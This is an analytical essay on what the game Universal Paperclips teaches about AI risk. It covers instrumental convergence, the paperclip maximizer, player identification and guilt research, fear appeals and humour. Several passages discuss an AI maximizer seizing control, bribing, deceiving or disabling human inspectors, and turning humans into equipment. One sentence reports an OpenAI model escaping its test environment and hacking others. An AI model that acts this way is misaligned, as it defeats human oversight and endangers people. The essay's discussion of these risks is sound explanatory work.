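The total is largest when the player stops buying machines at $t = 900$, 100 seconds before the end, because a machine takes 100 seconds to earn back its price. By then the player has $e^9$, or about 8,100, machines, which make about 810,000 clips in the last 100 seconds. If the player can buy only whole machines, early growth is slower and the total falls to about 455,000, still about 455 times as many clips as the player would have made without expanding.

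The calculation doesn't depend on what the machines make. If they made doses of medicine instead of paperclips, and a new machine cost 100 doses, the best plan would still be to expand for 900 seconds and then save. Someone who wanted to cure as many people as possible would act the same way as someone who wanted paperclips, and would give nobody any medicine for those 900 seconds.

Changing the deadline or the amount wanted makes more difference than changing the product:

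| Goal | Best plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As many clips as possible in 1,000 seconds | Expand for 900 seconds, then save | About 810,000 clips |
| As many doses as possible in 1,000 seconds | Expand for 900 seconds, then save | About 810,000 doses |
| As many clips as possible in 90 seconds | Never expand | 90 clips |
| 500 clips within 1,000 seconds | No need to expand | 500 clips after 500 seconds |
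| 500 clips as soon as possible | Expand for about 161 seconds, then save | 500 clips after about 261 seconds |

With only 90 seconds, no new machine can make back what was spent on it, so even a maximizer stays small. A player who needs 500 clips by the end can wait for the first machine to make them. Expanding would also work, but the goal gives no reason to do it. Expansion becomes worthwhile again if the player is in a hurry, and may be worthwhile if the first machine could break down, since a spare would make reaching 500 clips more likely. Similarly, the agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips keeps acquiring equipment to check the count. A modest target removes the reason to expand only if the agent doesn't mind waiting and is sure enough of success.

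The medicine example also changes if patients need treatment urgently. Suppose each dose loses more than 1 per cent of its value for every second of delay. The stock of machines grows by only 1 per cent a second, so expansion can't make up for the loss, and the best plan is to hand out each dose immediately.

The example also assumes that the agent can exchange its product for more machines. An agent that wants to count grains of sand can't buy equipment with its count. It might still want resources, but it would need another way to get them. In *Universal Paperclips*, the player at first sells clips to fund growth and later uses clips directly to build more machines, which makes the path from the goal to more resources unusually short.

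Lantz's game has no deadline for making clips and no number that counts as enough, and its clips don't lose value if the player waits. Players therefore see none of these exceptions, and they could easily conclude that having any goal is a reason to expand without limit. That is a stronger claim than Arbital's, which is that certain strategies are best for most goals.

Playing gives the least support to the last step, from the player to an AI. In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky defines the maximizer as an agent that always prefers the action it expects to lead to more paperclips. By this definition, the agent will expand if it knows that expanding leads to more paperclips. Formal results on power-seeking can help show how far this reasoning extends to other agents. Whether anyone will build such a machine is a separate question, and buying factories in a game teaches the player nothing about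 it.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a forum essay, challenges the assumption that such a machine would keep its goal. The essay accepts that intelligence doesn't imply human morality and that very strange minds are possible, but denies that we should expect a reflective AI that keeps improving itself to remain bound to a thin goal that emerged in training. If that is right, a paperclip maximizer is possible but a poor prediction. Players are reflective and do get tired of paperclips, but this is weak evidence for the essay's view because they have other goals to go back to, and Bostrom's machine has none. By his argument, it would judge any proposed change to its goal by how many paperclips would result.

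### Who wrote the rewards

A sceptic could say that players hoard because Lantz wrote rules that reward hoarding. He let creativity grow faster than the number of processors, and he gave humans no way to fight back. On this view, players' behaviour reflects those rules and is not evidence about AI.

A small change to the example's rules can change what the player learns. Suppose inspectors shut down any operation that has more than ten machines, and the player has no way to influence them. The best plan is then to expand to ten machines, which takes about 230 seconds, and save from that point on. The player ends with about 7,700 clips. They still want as many clips as possible, but they stop expanding less than a quarter of the way through. They might conclude that an intelligent machine would respect sensible limits.

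The sceptic is right that players' behaviour is not evidence of what real AI systems will do. According to *50 Years of Text Games*, two million people had played *Universal Paperclips* by the time Lantz gave his podcast interview. Even if all of them hoarded resources, that would show only that the game's rules led players to hoard.

But a game can convey an argument without proving it, as Bostrom's story about paperclip factories does. The story helps readers see what would follow if a machine had an unlimited goal, plenty of time, a way to turn output into more capacity, and no one able to stop it. Under those conditions expansion is the best plan, whoever writes the rules. Players can learn this from Lantz's game, but they need other evidence to judge whether the conditions are likely to hold.

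The inspectors fit this argument too. A maximizer makes about 800,000 fewer clips under their limit, so it would have a strong reason to bribe, deceive or disable them if it had any chance of succeeding. A game that included such inspectors could teach players why a machine might work against human control, which Lantz's version mostly leaves out.

The sceptic's better complaint is that Lantz never tells the player that there is no deadline and that nobody resists, so the player has to notice these conditions unaided. This is close to Frasca's point about the strike game.

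### A human at the screen

The other main difficulty, which Schmalzer himself raises, is that the player sees labelled buttons and ordinary numbers, which Lantz designed for human eyes and hands. A computer wouldn't need a screen to find out what it was doing. Schmalzer borrows Bogost's view that nothing can fully cross the barriers between things, and concedes that players get some sense of how a computer "thinks" but never have its perspective. Removing the interface wouldn't help either. Boluk and LeMieux, whom Schmalzer cites, tried to imagine a game completely indifferent to its players and concluded that nobody could use it.

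The Vice reviewer's reactions weaken the claim that players learn what it is like to be something very unlike a human. The reviewer felt fear and grief while dismantling the machine, and guilt while using up the last of the wire. Bostrom's argument does not require a maximizer to feel any of this. The maximizer is so inhuman because it cares about nothing except paperclips, and a player can imitate that only by forgetting about other things for a while.

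The claim about instrumental convergence holds up much better. People reason from ends to means all the time, and a player who goes from "I want more clips" to "I need more machines" does the same. The player doesn't need to know what it is like to be a computer, or whether it is like anything. In the medicine example, the person who hoards could be a kindly doctor. It may even help that the player is human, because they find out for themselves that hoarding doesn't require malice or an alien psychology. But they then learn about convergence through ordinary human reasoning, without having the experience Yudkowsky describes.

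One way to test what a player has learned would be to give them 100 clips, 90 seconds and a machine that makes one clip per second, and ask them to finish with as many clips as possible. A second machine would cost 100 clips. A player who understands why expanding usually produces more clips would keep the 100 and finish with 190. One who has picked up only the habit of expanding would buy the machine and finish with 180.

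## The view that it makes players sympathize with the machine

A player who spends hours working out what would help the machine may end up on its side. Identification is weaker than that, because it means taking on the machine's goals and viewpoint during play, which doesn't imply approval. Empathy means sharing or imagining the machine's feelings, even though it may not have any. Sympathy means caring how things turn out for the machine. Complicity means having a part in a wrong, and a player can feel complicit without any warmth towards the machine.

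A player who buys a factory because it will make more clips is identifying with the machine. A player who pictures the machine alone at the end of the universe and feels lonely is empathizing with it, and one who hopes for the machine's sake that it beats the Drifters is sympathizing with it. A player who releases the HypnoDrones and thinks "I did that" feels complicit.

The worry is that players who identify with the machine come to sympathize with it, and that some of this sympathy outlasts the game and makes them judge real AI systems less harshly. Each step could fail. People identify with characters they would never want to win in reality, the sympathy may fade within a day, and fondness for a paperclip machine might not extend to real AI products. Evidence for the worry has to come from players' reports and from psychologists' experiments on playing villains.

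### Grief for a machine

The most vivid report is the review in Vice, which opens with messages from a friend of the reviewer as he plays. The share of the universe he has explored stays at zero to twelve decimal places for a long time, then starts to climb. By the time it has passed 20 per cent, he is unexpectedly upset. "Only a few moments," he writes. "Hold my hand?" He may have been upset about the universe, the machine, or just the end of a game that had absorbed him for hours.

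The reviewer was grieving for the machine, though it is less clear what the friend was mourning. The reviewer felt fear and grief while removing the drones, factories and processors, which the review calls "your body", and compared the experience to body horror. Humanity left the screen at the end of stage one, and the review's plot summary covers its destruction in part of one sentence. The review gives two paragraphs to the dismantling and the last clicks.

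Yet the reviewer identified with the machine and grieved for it without taking its side, and came away more wary of optimization. In the same essay, the reviewer imagines civilizations making last stands against the probes, and the paperclip becoming a symbol "worse than the swastika". The essay ends with a warning that markets, governments and media businesses also get out of control when they optimize for a goal, and produce results their designers would find repulsive. This is only one player, and a writer who had an unusually strong reaction was more likely to publish an essay.

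### What players take from a villain

*The video game experience as 'true' identification*, by Klimmt, Hefner and Vorderer, offers an explanation of why a player might grieve for a machine represented only by numbers. It defines identification as a shift in how players perceive themselves. A film viewer may respond to a character as a separate person, but a player adopts some of the character's properties. In an experiment with 60 male players, *Cognitive Processes Involved in Video Game Identification* found that those who had played the shooter *Call of Duty 2* described themselves as less gentle and more soldier-like than a control group did.

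On this theory, players temporarily adopt properties they value. *Identification with the Player Character as Determinant of Video Game Enjoyment* suggests that people enjoy becoming someone else partly because they can forget their own problems for a while. Playing a paperclip machine may offer this relief unusually well because the machine has only one goal. A player could enjoy its focus and reach without adopting its indifference to people.

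A brief change in self-perception might still affect what people do next. In *Know Thy Avatar*, Yoon and Vargas (2014) randomly assigned 194 undergraduates to play a five-minute fighting game as Superman, as Voldemort (the Harry Potter villain) or as a plain circle. The students then did a taste test they believed was unrelated. Each tasted either chocolate or chili sauce and poured some for a future participant, who would supposedly have to eat all of it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Virtual Avatars May Impact Real-World Behavior*, the Superman players poured nearly twice as much chocolate as chili sauce, and the Voldemort players did roughly the reverse.

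In a second experiment, with 125 undergraduates, some played while others watched a demonstration and imagined themselves as the character, and then everyone poured chili sauce. People who played the villain poured more than those who watched him, and people who played the hero poured less than those who watched. If that result holds generally, playing as a dangerous AI could affect people more than reading about one.

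But the amount of chili sauce the students poured measured their willingness to harm a stranger a few minutes after playing, and nobody asked them whether they now thought better of Voldemort. Identification doesn't seem to explain the result either. On a seven-point scale, the students' average identification was 3.90 with Superman, 3.54 with Voldemort and 3.88 with the circle, and it didn't correlate significantly with how much they poured. Yoon and Vargas suggest that the excitement of playing may matter more.

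Psychologists call this kind of conformity to an avatar, the figure that represents a player on screen, the Proteus effect. *Avatar characteristics induce users' behavioral conformity with small-to-medium effect sizes* (Ratan, Beyea and colleagues, 2019) combined 46 experiments with 3,867 participants. The average correlation between the avatar people received and their later behaviour or attitudes was 0.24, so the avatar accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation (the correlation squared). Yoon and Vargas's second experiment had one of the largest correlations in the collection, 0.53, which corresponds to 28 per cent of the variation.

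Even the average may be too high. The smaller experiments tended to report larger effects, which often happens when small studies with weak results go unpublished. A standard correction for this reduced the average correlation to 0.18, which accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation. Two of the experiments found almost no effect, and few repeated an earlier study's avatars or measurements. Ratan and colleagues still consider the effect reliable, and point out that small studies may have found larger effects because they used expensive virtual-reality equipment.

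Only five of the 46 experiments measured how people behaved after they stopped using the avatar, which is the behaviour that matters for the worry about AI. *Universal Paperclips* also has no avatar in the usual sense, since its players never see a body or a face that might suggest how to behave.

In a later experiment, Ahn, Grizzard and Lee (2021) did ask players what they thought of a villain they had just controlled. For *How Do Video Games Elicit Guilt in Players?*, they had 101 students play the same seven-minute chapter of *Heavy Rain*, a game about a serial killer. About half had read that their character, Scott Shelby, was a detective working for a victim's family. The others had read that he was the killer, posing as a detective. In the chapter, Shelby questions a victim's mother, who ends up in tears.

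Students rated Shelby from 1 (bad) to 7 (good). Those who believed he was the killer gave him an average of 2.17, while the other group gave him 5.18. Playing as a murderer had clearly not persuaded the first group that he was a good man, but they did not rate him before playing, so we can't tell whether it softened their view a little. The worse students thought of Shelby, the less they regarded his actions as their own.

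Lantz's game may avoid this distancing because it doesn't introduce the machine as a villain. The player sells paperclips and cures baldness long before the drones appear, and may be used to calling the machine "I" by the time it does anything terrible. The students in the *Heavy Rain* experiment knew before they started that Shelby was the killer. Telling them afterwards would have been closer to what happens in *Universal Paperclips*.

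### Complicity as the lesson

A defender of such games can accept that players identify with the machine and still reject the worry. A detective can understand why a murderer moved the body without endorsing it. Players may likewise understand the machine without endorsing it, since the game requires them to plan as it would but not to approve of its plan. A bolder defence is that the game should make players uncomfortable. A player who destroys humanity while watching a number rise has learned how easily a goal can crowd out everything else, and may feel uneasy about having gone along with it.

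Experiments show that people feel guilty about what they do in games. For *Being Bad in a Video Game Can Make Us Morally Sensitive* (2014), Grizzard, Tamborini and colleagues recruited 185 students. Some played a shooter for about ten minutes as a terrorist or a United Nations soldier. The rest wrote about a time they had felt guilty or about an ordinary day. Those who played as terrorists reported about half a standard deviation more guilt than those who played as soldiers ($d = 0.51$, $p = 0.04$).

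The students also answered a questionnaire about what matters to them morally. Among students who had played the game, those who felt guiltier gave more weight to care and fairness, the two values that unjust violence violates. Guilt was not significantly linked to loyalty, authority or purity. Grizzard and colleagues conclude that wrongdoing in a game can make players more morally sensitive, provided they feel guilty about it.

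That conclusion goes further than the data support. Playing the terrorist hardly correlated with how much students valued care ($r = 0.07$) or fairness ($r = 0.13$), so it did not noticeably raise either score overall. People who already cared more about harm may simply have felt guiltier. Grizzard and colleagues reply that an earlier study, which measured moral values before play, found almost no such link, but that study used different players. Grizzard and colleagues also left out nearly a third of the students who had played (30 of 98), because these students couldn't correctly say which side they had been on.

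The finding about guilt itself is better supported. In *Testing Moral Disengagement and Proteus Effect Predictions on Feelings of Guilt* (Huang-Isherwood and Peña, 2021), 179 students played a shooter as either a gang member fighting police or a police officer fighting a gang. Those who played as gang members felt guiltier, by almost the same margin as in the terrorist experiment ($d = 0.53$).

Huang-Isherwood and Peña also asked participants how much they agreed that carrying a gun makes a person feel strong and safe. On a 17-point scale, average agreement rose from 5.45 before the game to 6.79 after it, and the rise did not differ significantly by role. No group played a game without guns, and the first questionnaire came about three weeks earlier on average, so the game may not have caused all of the change. Still, the result suggests that players can feel guilty about a role while coming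 to see its tools more favorably. A player of *Universal Paperclips* might likewise feel bad about humanity's fate and yet become more comfortable with relentless optimization.

Guilt also seems to fade with repeated play, which matters for a game that takes hours. In *Repeated Play Reduces Video Games' Ability to Elicit Guilt*, Grizzard, Tamborini and colleagues (2017) had people play one violent game on four days, in a role that either justified the violence or didn't. On the fifth day everyone played as a terrorist in a different game. According to Huang-Isherwood and Peña's summary, those who had spent four days in the unjustified role felt less guilty in the new game.

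In an account published by the University at Buffalo (2016), Grizzard gives two possible explanations. Repetition may numb players to anything that would normally make them feel guilty, or players may develop tunnel vision as they learn to ignore whatever doesn't help them win. *Universal Paperclips* imposes a kind of tunnel vision from the start, because its screen has no figures about people's welfare.

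Moral concern might also return. The British Psychological Society, commenting on the 2014 experiment, suggests that a player may be troubled at first, then blasé, then extremely troubled again. The Vice reviewer's feelings did surge at the end of the game. But the reviewer felt guilty about clicking too fast and using up twenty of the last inches of wire in a few seconds, whereas a lesson about complicity would call for guilt about the end of humanity, which had happened hours earlier.

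A designer could probably direct more of the player's sympathy toward the humans. Huang-Isherwood and Peña describe an earlier experiment in which players felt guiltier when they had some personal information about their opponents. The human supervisors in Lantz's game have no names and never speak as individuals. If a supervisor congratulated the player on the baldness cure, then stopped replying after the HypnoDrones went out, the player might feel complicit in something done to people.

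### Expecting the machine to bargain

The detective's understanding is useful only if the reasons he works out are really the murderer's. Players can correctly work out why the machine wants more processors, because that follows from wanting more clips. They are more likely to be wrong about what would make it stop, since they may look to their own feelings. A player bored by the long waits of stage two may expect the machine to get bored with paperclips. Someone proud of an enormous network of factories may expect it to hesitate before scrapping them, and a player who regretted releasing the drones may think the machine could repent too.

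A player who hates the machine could make this mistake as easily as one who sympathizes with it, and could then support a hopeless plan for controlling a real machine.

Parts of the game encourage the mistake. The player can entertain the drone swarm, which suggests that drones get bored. The Emperor of Drift offers exile in a world where the player can live "with meaning and purpose", as if the machine needed these. The Vice reviewer interprets accepting the offer as recognizing that the goal matters only because of the satisfaction it brings. That is true of the player, who makes paperclips for the satisfaction, but Bostrom's machine values the clips themselves and wouldn't accept satisfaction as a substitute.

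Arbital's *You can't get more paperclips that way* describes how people who imagine a paperclip maximizer tend to argue with it as they would with a boss. They look for a policy that is good for humans, point out that it would also produce paperclips, and expect the maximizer to agree. But the maximizer will reject that policy if another would produce more paperclips.

One plea discussed on Arbital relies on the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, by which two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Humans could offer to make paperclips for Clippy in return for their lives. This would produce some clips, but Clippy could produce more by taking the humans apart and using their atoms to build specialized clip-making machines. Ricardo's law only compares trading with not trading, and does not cover cases where one party can turn the other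 into equipment.

Another plea is that humans have varied experience and might make useful suggestions. Arbital answers that Clippy could archive the contents of every human brain, then simulate a much wider variety of minds in a wider variety of situations.

People may keep defending such pleas after hearing the answer. Arbital compares these people to an employee who asks for a raise for the good of the company. When the boss suggests spending the money on computers instead, the employee immediately starts believing that computers do little for productivity. Nobody has yet watched a real Clippy reject a clever argument, so nothing forces people to give theirs up.

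As a remedy, Arbital suggests imagining a time machine instead of a mind. The machine emits whatever signals lead to the most paperclips in the future, and since there is nobody to persuade, the reader only has to ask what those signals would be. Arbital also recommends studying evolutionary biology. Researchers in that field before the 1960s too expected a process to produce results that humans would find nice, and often argued that natural selection would lead animals to limit their own breeding to protect the environment.

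Arbital's claim describes the general case and has exceptions. A paperclip maximizer can do best by sparing people as long as they have something it can't more easily take or replace. Humans are in that position in stage one of *Universal Paperclips*, until the HypnoDrones make their permission unnecessary. A player who notices that the bargain ended without a change in the machine's goal has good reason not to rely on a machine's gratitude, and to ask what humans could still withhold from it.

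The most tempting plea is probably that the machine should spare the Earth because it would lose so little. If a paperclip weighs about a gram, the game's Earth would supply 5.9 octillion of the 30 septendecillion clips in its universe, or about one in every five octillion. A human conqueror who already had more than enough might well spare one planet for so small a loss. But a maximizer never has enough clips, so it would refuse unless the survivors could offer something worth more to it than the 5.9 octillion it could make from the Earth. Lantz's players never face this choice, because the game moves on to the rest of the universe only after they have used up the Earth.

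## The view that it makes catastrophe feel inevitable

Every player who finishes *Universal Paperclips* uses up the Earth along the way, and no human in the game can stop them. The supervisors never take back a processor or cancel a project. Players can be delayed, but the rules include no way to lose. According to Vice, a player who has made a complete mess of things can unlock a hidden ability to go back in time and start again.

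The upgrades also only make the machine faster, richer or more trusted, and none gives humans a way to switch it off. The player does have to choose to release the HypnoDrones, and could go on selling paperclips instead. Vice mentions in passing that some players keep the machine "in its lane". But the rest of the game is locked until the drones are released, and in a genre where the main reward is the next upgrade, few players are likely to hold off for long. Wired reported that 450,000 people played in the first 11 days, most of them to the end.

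On this view, players may conclude that AI development inevitably ends in disaster. Players of Molleindustria's fast-food game try to run a clean company, fail, and decide that nobody could. Players of Lantz's game get the same result whatever they try, and may decide that there was never an alternative. The Vice reviewer, who loved the game, called its conclusion "awful, inevitable". Anyone who believes that disaster from real AI is inevitable has little reason to support a law or treaty that might prevent it.

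### "You just win"

Yudkowsky thinks part of this inevitability is accurate. He told Wired that there is no long fight with the humans because the AI is too smart. "You just win," he said. The contest would be over by the time anyone saw the drones.

This is a claim about what happens if such an AI exists. Whether anyone will build one is a different matter. Let $B$ be the event that somebody builds a superintelligent machine with a goal like the paperclip maximizer's, and $D$ the event that this machine destroys humanity. Then

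$$P(D) = P(B) \times P(D \mid B).$$

"You just win" means that $P(D \mid B)$, the chance of disaster if someone builds the machine, is close to 1. Suppose a player starts out thinking that this chance is 0.5 and that there is a 0.2 chance of anyone building the machine, which makes the overall chance of disaster 0.1. If the game persuades the player to raise $P(D \mid B)$ to 0.9, the overall chance should rise to 0.18. A player who comes away thinking that the overall chance is 0.9 has confused it with $P(D \mid B)$.

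The game contains no argument about $P(B)$, because it opens after somebody has built the machine and given it its goal. Yudkowsky's own warnings are conditional. Lawfare quotes a sentence he wrote with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which says that everyone will die if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet, builds an artificial superintelligence" with anything like current techniques. The title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also conditional.

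Believing the conditional claim could even make disaster less likely. A company that expects such a machine to kill everyone, including its owners, has a strong reason not to build one, unless it thinks its own would be an exception. But a company that believes somebody will build one anyway may prefer to build it first.

Players can easily miss the "if", since they never see anyone decide whether to build the machine. They also expect to be able to finish the game if they persist, because designers usually make games that way. The machine wins partly because it is superintelligent in the story and partly because of this convention, and players can't tell how much each contributes. If Lantz had cast the player as the human supervisor, the same convention would have led players to expect that humans could control the machine.

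The availability heuristic may add to the confusion. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how to campaign about AI risk, describes it as the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone who has spent an evening turning the planet into wire in a game has a vivid example of an AI takeover, and probably no equally vivid example of a laboratory deciding against a project. It is less clear how much an example affects people's estimates when they know it is fictional.

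### When the machine gets stuck

The Wired article that contains "You just win" also describes how its reporter got stuck. The reporter had allocated resources badly in stage one and couldn't get enough memory to release the HypnoDrones. After hours without progress, the reporter mentioned this on the phone to Lantz, who replied that "a lot of people have gotten stuck", blamed a flaw in his design, and suggested opening the browser's JavaScript console and adding ten to the memory. The reporter compared this to the Kobayashi Maru, a test in *Star Trek* that nobody can win without reprogramming it. Lantz emailed a link, the reporter changed the code, and the next paragraph of the article reads "I destroy the world."

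In that game, humanity was safe while the machine lacked memory, and the machine got more only because two humans helped it. Most stuck players probably see a game that won't advance as broken, though they could instead take it as a lesson in how easily a takeover might fail. Lantz also saw it as broken and offered a fix.

Growth also stalls for players who eventually finish. Vice describes long waits and machinery so vast that it becomes almost impossible to control. But these delays only make the game take longer, because no human in it uses them to intervene. If a real AI stalled for several days, people might have a chance to notice what it was doing and respond.

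Later the player's own probes defect, which is a good reason to doubt that a maximizer could control everything it makes. But this happens after Earth is gone, so it comes too late to help anyone on Earth.

Even the ending can vary, since the player can accept the Emperor of Drift's offer of exile. But exile means starting the game again, and Vice imagines the machine "chasing down extremely realistic simulated humans until the end of time".

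All these setbacks come from the machine's own planning, equipment or probes. A player could notice them all, conclude that such a machine might fail, and still believe that people could do nothing to make it fail.

### Two games about refusing

Frasca, who imagined the game about a strike, also made a game in which the player can refuse to cause the disaster. In *September 12th* (2003), the player looks down on a Middle Eastern city where terrorists walk among civilians, and can fire missiles at the terrorists, but the missiles also kill civilians. PopMatters' *September 12th, A Toy World* explains that nobody can win or lose, and the player decides only whether and where to shoot. The blog jill/txt describes women wailing over the dead while the launcher reloads. A mourner stands up, flickers between civilian and terrorist clothing, and always ends up as a terrorist. In the launch announcement,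 preserved in The NEXT's *September 12th, A Toy World*, Frasca says the screen is full of terrorists after a couple of minutes.

Frasca's rules determine the result as firmly as Lantz's do. On its website, his group answered the question of whether its games were biased with "Of course they are." Critics argued about whether such a simple game was a simulation at all. One writer on Grand Text Auto, a blog about digital media, agreed in 2003 that it wasn't much of one but thought it had "enough behavior to it to make its point".

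Here, however, the player can decline the action that leads to the bad result. New terrorists come from mourning, so by Frasca's description a player who never fires should create none. The player learns that terrorism grows if the bombing continues, which leaves open what to do instead. Frasca used that inevitable result to argue for a different choice. He said that he wanted people to think critically about American strategy, and that terrorism should be fought "in a more intelligent way".

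*Train* (2009), a board game by Brenda Romero (then Brenda Brathwaite), makes refusal harder. Three players load small yellow figures into railway cars and move the cars along a track. On each turn, a player rolls a die to add passengers or advance the car, draws a card, or plays one. When a car reaches the end of the line, its player turns over a card and learns that the destination is a Nazi extermination camp. Romero lists two questions that the game raises: "Will people blindly follow the rules?" and "Will people stand by and watch?"

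Under the written rules, the game "ends when it ends", so the players have to decide when to stop. Logas (2011), in *Meta-Rules and Complicity in Brenda Brathwaite's Train*, argues that the unwritten rules of board games keep players going. People expect to play to win, to finish what they start and not to spoil the game for others, which makes quitting an act of rebellion. Even players who have worked out where the trains are going often keep quiet. They try to derail the other cars without saying why, and the other players get frustrated and work against them.

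At one session that Logas watched, a player delivered his passengers to the camp and then took his train back to the start for more. A woman in the audience asked Romero whether she could interfere, and Romero shrugged and smiled. The woman began questioning the player, another spectator asked whether the players had read the card, and the game gradually stopped. Other players have resisted while still playing. According to GamesBeat's *Brenda Romero’s Train board game will make you ponder*, one hid passengers under the board and another declared that they were going to Denmark, where some Jews found safety. Kaufman, in the journal Game Studies, counts walking away as one of the players' choices.

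### Can closing the tab count?

A player can close *Universal Paperclips* before releasing the HypnoDrones, much as a player of *Train* can refuse to move the train. But a first-time player finds out what the drones do by releasing them. In *Train*, the first card reveals the destination while other passengers are still on the board, and stopping then saves them. Once the drones are released in Lantz's game, nobody on Earth is left to save, and stopping can spare only the rest of the universe. Only someone who has played before or read about the game can stop in time knowing what the drones would do.

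The player's reason for quitting matters too. People close browser tabs because they are bored or it is late. In Wordshore's *The unclicked life is not worth living So crates* (2019), a discussion on the community site MetaFilter, one person wrote "This game will not have me again." Another was "vehemently not clicking", because an earlier discussion had led to a relapse into a different clicker game. Both were protecting their own time, not humanity. No other players or spectators are there to ask why someone quit. Walking away also doesn't stop the game, because the clips keep accumulating in an open tab, whereas the cars in *Train* move only when somebody moves them.

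An informed player could still close the tab as a protest, but it is harder to say whose refusal that would represent. Players of *Train* take the role of the people who organized the transports, who could have refused. In *Universal Paperclips* the player is a maximizer, and an AI that made fewer paperclips to spare humanity would not be a maximizer. In the AI argument, the refusal that matters would come from people who could decline to build the machine or could switch it off, and Lantz's game has no role for them.

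A player can take on such a role from outside the game. Rhizome's critic felt like an amateur researcher lending an AI some processing power, and a player who feels that way can withdraw the power by closing the tab. That is a real refusal, but it could also mislead players about how easily an AI can be shut down, because the AI in this game has no way to keep the tab open.

### A threat with nothing to do about it

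A fear appeal is a message that tries to scare people into protecting themselves. Witte (1992), in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why some of these messages fail. According to the model, people who see a serious threat and believe they can avert it tend to control the danger by doing something about it. Those who see the threat but no way to avert it tend to control their fear instead, by avoiding or rejecting the message.

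To believe they can avert a threat, people must believe that some action would work (response efficacy) and that they are able to take it (self-efficacy). *Universal Paperclips* gives players no reason to believe either about AI, since no human action in the game prevents the takeover. Witte's model therefore predicts that frightened players will dismiss the danger or avoid thinking about it. Dismissing the danger differs from fatalism, because a fatalist accepts that the danger is real but thinks nothing will help.

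Frightening messages have worked better in studies than the model suggests. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with 27,372 people in total. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. When a strongly frightening message also told people that they could do something about the threat, it moved them 0.43 standard deviations further than a weaker message did. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, said in the University of Illinois's *There is something to fear* (2015) that there were "no identifiable circumstances" in which fear appeals backfired.

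Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated the two beliefs, using 158 comparisons and 19,736 people. Fear appeals worked better when they included evidence that the recommended action was effective. Reassuring people that they could take the action made no detectable difference. Casting doubt on whether the action worked also made no detectable difference, which counts against the idea that a hopeless message must do harm. But the study covered messages that recommended an action, often a health measure such as vaccination. A game that recommends nothing is a different case, and individuals have no comparable way to protect themselves from a superintelligence.

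Experiments on AI come closer, though none of those below measured fatalism directly. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes one from an Oxford master's dissertation, which randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a frightening article about AI risk, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or none. The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most, and 9 per cent of its readers gave the highest rating, against 2 per cent of the control group. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, though not significantly higher than after the others, and Johanna attributes this partly to readers' belief that regulation would work. Readers who felt more fear also tended to support regulation more, so they had not simply given up. However, the study used only one article for each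 kind of appeal, and Johanna warns that it tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

Telling people that a technology is definitely coming may not change their minds much. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 study in which Anil Menon and a colleague, Zhang, told randomly chosen groups that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. People given an early date were not significantly more alarmed than those given a distant one. The study was about jobs rather than extinction, but it suggests that a few hours with a game might not change people's forecasts much either.

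In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans to choose repeatedly among 18 messages about AI. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. In earlier survey work in five countries, respondents described technological change as something that happens to them. If players already feel this way, a game in which humans are helpless would fit what they believe. But all four researchers work for campaigning, communications or policy organizations, and they measured which messages people found compelling, not whether anyone took action or lost hope.

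Focus groups run by a polling firm in July and August 2026 point to a more effective story. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that both conservatives and liberals responded well to a case for safety guardrails that began with present harms, then described the recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophe. The listeners heard about a threat together with something they could support, though focus groups can't show which part persuaded them.

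The clearest evidence that alarm needn't lead to fatalism comes from a talk Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared 89 people's answers before and after the talk. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 per cent. The audience had chosen to come, there was no control group, and one of the researchers was the speaker, so the size of the change may not mean much. Still, people became more worried and more eager for action at the same time. The survey had told them to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", whereas *Universal Paperclips* builds in much the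 same assumption without telling players.

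## The view that it makes the danger a joke

Some players spend much of *Universal Paperclips* laughing, so they finish it neither frightened nor resigned. Lantz meant them to laugh, telling Wired that in a game about maximizing an arbitrary quantity, he thought "it would be so funny if you were an AI and making paperclips". The genre had begun as a joke, according to 50 Years of Text Games. In *Progress Quest* (2002), a parody of online role-playing games, the player creates a fantasy hero and then watches the program do all the fighting. *Cow Clicker* similarly mocked Facebook games.

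On this view, a player who laughs at a silly product in a genre known for parody may dismiss the whole idea of dangerous AI as absurd fiction. Such a player may never see a threat at all, unlike the frightened people in Witte's model, who may reject a threat they can't avert.

### Who the joke is on

Much of the comedy comes from the rewards, since the humans in the game give the machine more power for curing baldness than for bringing about world peace.

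This joke makes fun of the humans, and it helps the argument about AI, because supervisors who are so easily won over give even an indifferent machine a reason to please them. At least one player, Alberto Roldán, a filmmaker who was writing a screenplay based on the game, took the satire seriously. He saw the supervisors, who accept ever larger gifts, as technology billionaires with little interest in questioning what has made them rich. A passage about him is quoted in a comment on Jayson_Virissimo's forum post *The Unexpected Philosophical Depths of the Clicker Game Universal Paperclips* (2019), which links to a New Yorker article.

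The HypnoDrones are a different kind of joke. Sceptics are most likely to doubt that a machine could overpower billions of people, and in the game it does so with a gadget from a low-budget science fiction film. The joke spares Lantz from explaining the takeover. It does not harm a player's understanding of instrumental convergence, which concerns why a machine would seek control, not how it would get it. But a player deciding whether to believe in the danger needs a plausible method, and may conclude from the drones that nobody has thought of one.

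Lantz told GamesBeat that he didn't think of the plot's turns as twists and tried to make each step follow logically from the one before. GamesBeat's reviewer called the outcome "absurdist". Players have followed the argument if they laugh because sensible steps led to a monstrous result, but they may have missed it if they laugh because hypnotic drones are ridiculous.

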